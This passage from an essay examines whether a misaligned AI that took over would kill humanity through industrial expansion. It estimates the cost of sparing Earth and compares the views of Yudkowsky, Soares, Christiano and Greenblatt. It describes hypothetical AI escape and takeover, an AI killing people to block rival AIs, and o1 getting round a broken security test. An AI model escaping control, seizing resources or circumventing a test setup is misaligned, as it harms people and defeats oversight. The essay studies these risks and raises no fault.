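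Governments could hold trials in which one team hides a data centre or robot factory and another tries to find it, then compare the search time with how quickly automated factories double in practice. If inspectors typically needed a year and factories doubled every year, a state that cheated would have doubled its factories once by the time it was caught. If factories doubled every month, it would have doubled them twelve times, an increase of about 4,000-fold.

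## Would an expanding AI leave room for people?

If an AI outgrew everyone who could stop it, people might die even though it had no wish to harm them. People need breathable air, fresh water, temperatures within a narrow range, and sunlit land for growing food. An expanding industrial system would take up land and sunlight, use the same water and give off heat. Nate Soares argues in *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (The Great Simplification, 2025) that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people couldn't survive most of the transformations. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he called such deaths a side effect of an indifferent AI using the world's resources.

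### How expansion could kill people

An AI would probably put its first solar panels in deserts, which are sunny and have few people. But if the area covered by panels doubled every year, it would grow from a tenth of the world's land, about as much as people use for crops, to most of it in only three years.

Waste heat could do serious damage at about the same time, especially if the energy came from nuclear power. Many machines can work at temperatures that would kill crops and people, so an AI that cared about neither would have little reason to stop expanding at that point.

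A Dyson swarm would take longer to build, but it would cut off sunlight quickly near the end. If the swarm grew at 0.98 a year, as in the simplified version of the Mercury plan, it would go from catching 1% of the Sun's light to catching nearly all of it in less than five years. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) predicts that the biosphere would freeze at that point. That isn't certain, because the collectors have to get rid of the energy they absorb. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as it does now. But that power would arrive as infrared light, which crops can't use to grow, so harvests would fail even if the biosphere didn't freeze.

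Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest version of the worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its scenario, as retold in a Spectator review, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers and builds molecular factories. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail, fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil. In an online supplement to the book, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources. Hourly doubling would require nanotechnology that nobody has built, but ordinary factories that doubled once a year could reach dangerous levels of heat and land use within about ten years if nobody stopped them.

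### The abundance argument

One reply is that an AI would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to the physicist Frank Tipler, who made the claim in 2015. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the forum copy of an essay by Yudkowsky, compared sparing the Earth to setting aside land for national parks.

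Countries have national parks because enough people want them, but an AI indifferent to the Earth could use both the Earth and the asteroids, as long as it gained more from each than it used in taking it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the chemical energy in living things at around 100 million joules per square metre of land, equal to roughly ten days of sunlight. Over all the land on Earth, that is about 1.5 × 10²² joules. The Sun gives off that much in 40 microseconds, so it would add almost nothing to the energy supply of a finished Dyson swarm. For an AI just starting to expand, it would be a large reserve, equal to about 25 years of humanity's present energy use.

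The AI's first chips, mines and power stations would also be on Earth, and it would have to build its first rockets there. It would therefore need Earth most at the beginning, when a small gain in speed is also most useful.

Another reason Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill people is that, having built one superintelligence, they could build a second that might be a serious rival. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that even several AI guards for every person would use only a small share of the AI's resources. The commenter is probably right about an AI that already controls the solar system, but an AI still fighting for control might not have enough resources to guard everyone.

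If an AI cared about people slightly, abundance could matter a great deal, because protecting them would take only a small share of the AI's resources. Abundance alone would not protect people from an AI that was completely indifferent to them.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

(R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

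where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. A swarm that let this light through would lose 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy, as if it switched off for 14 thousandths of a second each year.

To keep the Earth sunlit, an AI would have to give up somewhat more than the light that reaches the planet. Because the Sun is much wider than the Earth, a swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 850,000 kilometres across for the Earth to receive full sunlight. About one part in 74,000 of the Sun's light would pass through this gap, though collectors farther out could catch whatever missed the Earth. The AI would also have to direct the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth, which would otherwise receive nearly twice as much power as it does now. A gap wouldn't help if the AI took the Sun itself apart. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that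 the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, which an AI might want to use to build computers.

Sparing the Earth could also slow the AI down. An AI that had to stay off most of the Earth's surface might start its industry in space with a thousandth of the equipment it could otherwise have had. That would put it ten doublings behind, a delay of ten years if its factories double every year or ten days if they double every day. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Those estimates fit a doubling time of days better than one of a year.

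An AI that wants to reach other galaxies permanently loses access to some of them if it delays, because the distance that the fastest probes can reach shrinks by about one light year for every year of waiting. If that distance is now 13 billion light years, a year's delay reduces the reachable volume by about three parts in 13 billion, because volume grows with the cube of distance. That is about one of the 4.13 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach.

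The table compares the costs for an AI that uses only the Sun for the next five billion years and for one that expands to all those galaxies. It assumes that every galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way.

| What the AI gives up | Share of its total if it uses only the Sun | Share of its total if it expands to 4.13 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 1 part in 2 billion | 1 part in 2 × 10³⁰ |
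| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 50 billion |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 4 billion |
| Ten years | 1 part in 500 million | 1 part in 400 million |

An AI that stayed near the Sun would lose more from giving up the Earth's sunlight than from waiting a year. For an AI heading for other galaxies, almost all of the loss would come from the delay.

All these losses are tiny, but only for an AI that is patient and has no rivals. If it discounted the future by 3% a year, waiting a month would reduce the value of everything it could gain by about 0.25%. If two AIs each doubled their number of factories every day, and one waited ten days to protect people, the other would end up with about 1,000 times as many factories.

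### Would slight concern for people be enough?

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that being able to afford something is no reason to buy it. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth, about $170 billion at the time, is $77. Arnault could give a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. The stranger also couldn't get the money by selling him a biscuit for $77, because Arnault can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, a large solar system doesn't help people unless the AI wants them to live. If it did want that, the solar system would hardly need to be large, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

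A commenter on the forum copy objected that people would only be asking to keep what they already had. In the commenter's version, Arnault takes over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and turns it into a $170 billion business. The founder then asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Most human owners would probably agree, but out of sympathy or obligation. The example therefore depends on the kind of concern that Yudkowsky doubts an AI would have.

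Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight and not settle for a few gigawatts. His simplest answer is that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would count it as a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and make it output the answer. This is evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that an AI would keep wanting more energy after finishing its task.

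Christiano accepts that a completely indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, but he considers this less likely than several other ways an AI could kill them. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, which a very weak preference for keeping them alive could outweigh. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend far more than that on many causes, including the welfare of fictional characters. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so he sees no reason to be confident that it wouldn't care about people at all. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between AIs, in which being a few days faster could win one side a much larger share.

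Greenblatt gives rough probabilities for the case where misaligned AIs have taken over. He gives about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. He allows a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, be locked in an industrial race, or never act on it. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs with stronger concern for people and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25%.

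Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of concern would be enough to save people, but he doubts that developers could produce even that much. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, he says that a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time still needs all of Windows 11. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Soares imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might alter people to suit its other preferences, much as a conservationist with enough power might remove painful parasites from nature.

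In the Bit Universe, a toy model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, even an agent that cares about a region turns nearly all the region's bits into 1s or burns them for energy, which would leave anyone there who preferred 0s worse off.

The Windows comparison is more convincing about a good future than about bare survival. An AI would need to understand a great deal about what people want in order to give them lives they would value, but to leave them alive it might need only some reluctance to destroy things that existed before it did. That reluctance seems much easier to instill, though nobody knows how often training would produce it or whether it would last as the AI became more capable.

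The AI's concern for people would also have to be strong enough to make it slow down. An AI that loses 1 point for every person killed and gains 1,000 for every star it can use would delay its expansion by only about 17 minutes to spare everyone, though the commenter on Greenblatt's notes who proposed this example thought it would slow down. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars, while a year's delay would lose it a galaxy of perhaps 250 billion stars. So an AI that always wants more might not give up even a tiny share of what it could reach. One that valued each extra star less than the one before might wait far longer.

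The two sides therefore disagree about steps that are not part of the abundance argument. Tipler denies that an indifferent AI would take the Earth's resources. Christiano and Greenblatt accept that it might, but deny that an AI that had taken over would almost certainly be indifferent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing people would take few resources, but deny that training is likely to produce the right kind of concern. The commenter with the 1,000-point stars accepted most of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt put it at 85%, and neither estimate is based on measurements of an AI system.

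### Why survival could still be a bad outcome

An AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, but that keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains might take a trillionth. The AI could also use an amount in between by letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter. He counts a brain simulation as death if the person would not have agreed to it.

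People could also die during the takeover, before the expansion began, and any survivors would lose control of their future. Including those deaths and a small chance that the AI actively wants to harm people, Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways that could go badly. An AI might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or gradually steer people into becoming something it prefers. They would regard even a happy "terrarium" as a tragedy, because people could otherwise have settled much of the universe. One commenter on the forum copy of Yudkowsky's essay was more worried about cruelty, arguing that if an AI could pick up a trillionth part concern for weaker beings, it could equally pick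 up a trillionth part enjoyment of their suffering, and that some people might prefer death to living under such an AI.

People who agree about these possibilities can still disagree about how much survival matters. Soares allows that an AI might leave humanity a small future, perhaps on a spare asteroid, but considers this minor compared with losing the rest of the universe. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The difference between a 50% chance of death and near-certainty is important to them, and the commenter thought it would be misleading to tell them that everyone will almost certainly die if that isn't true.
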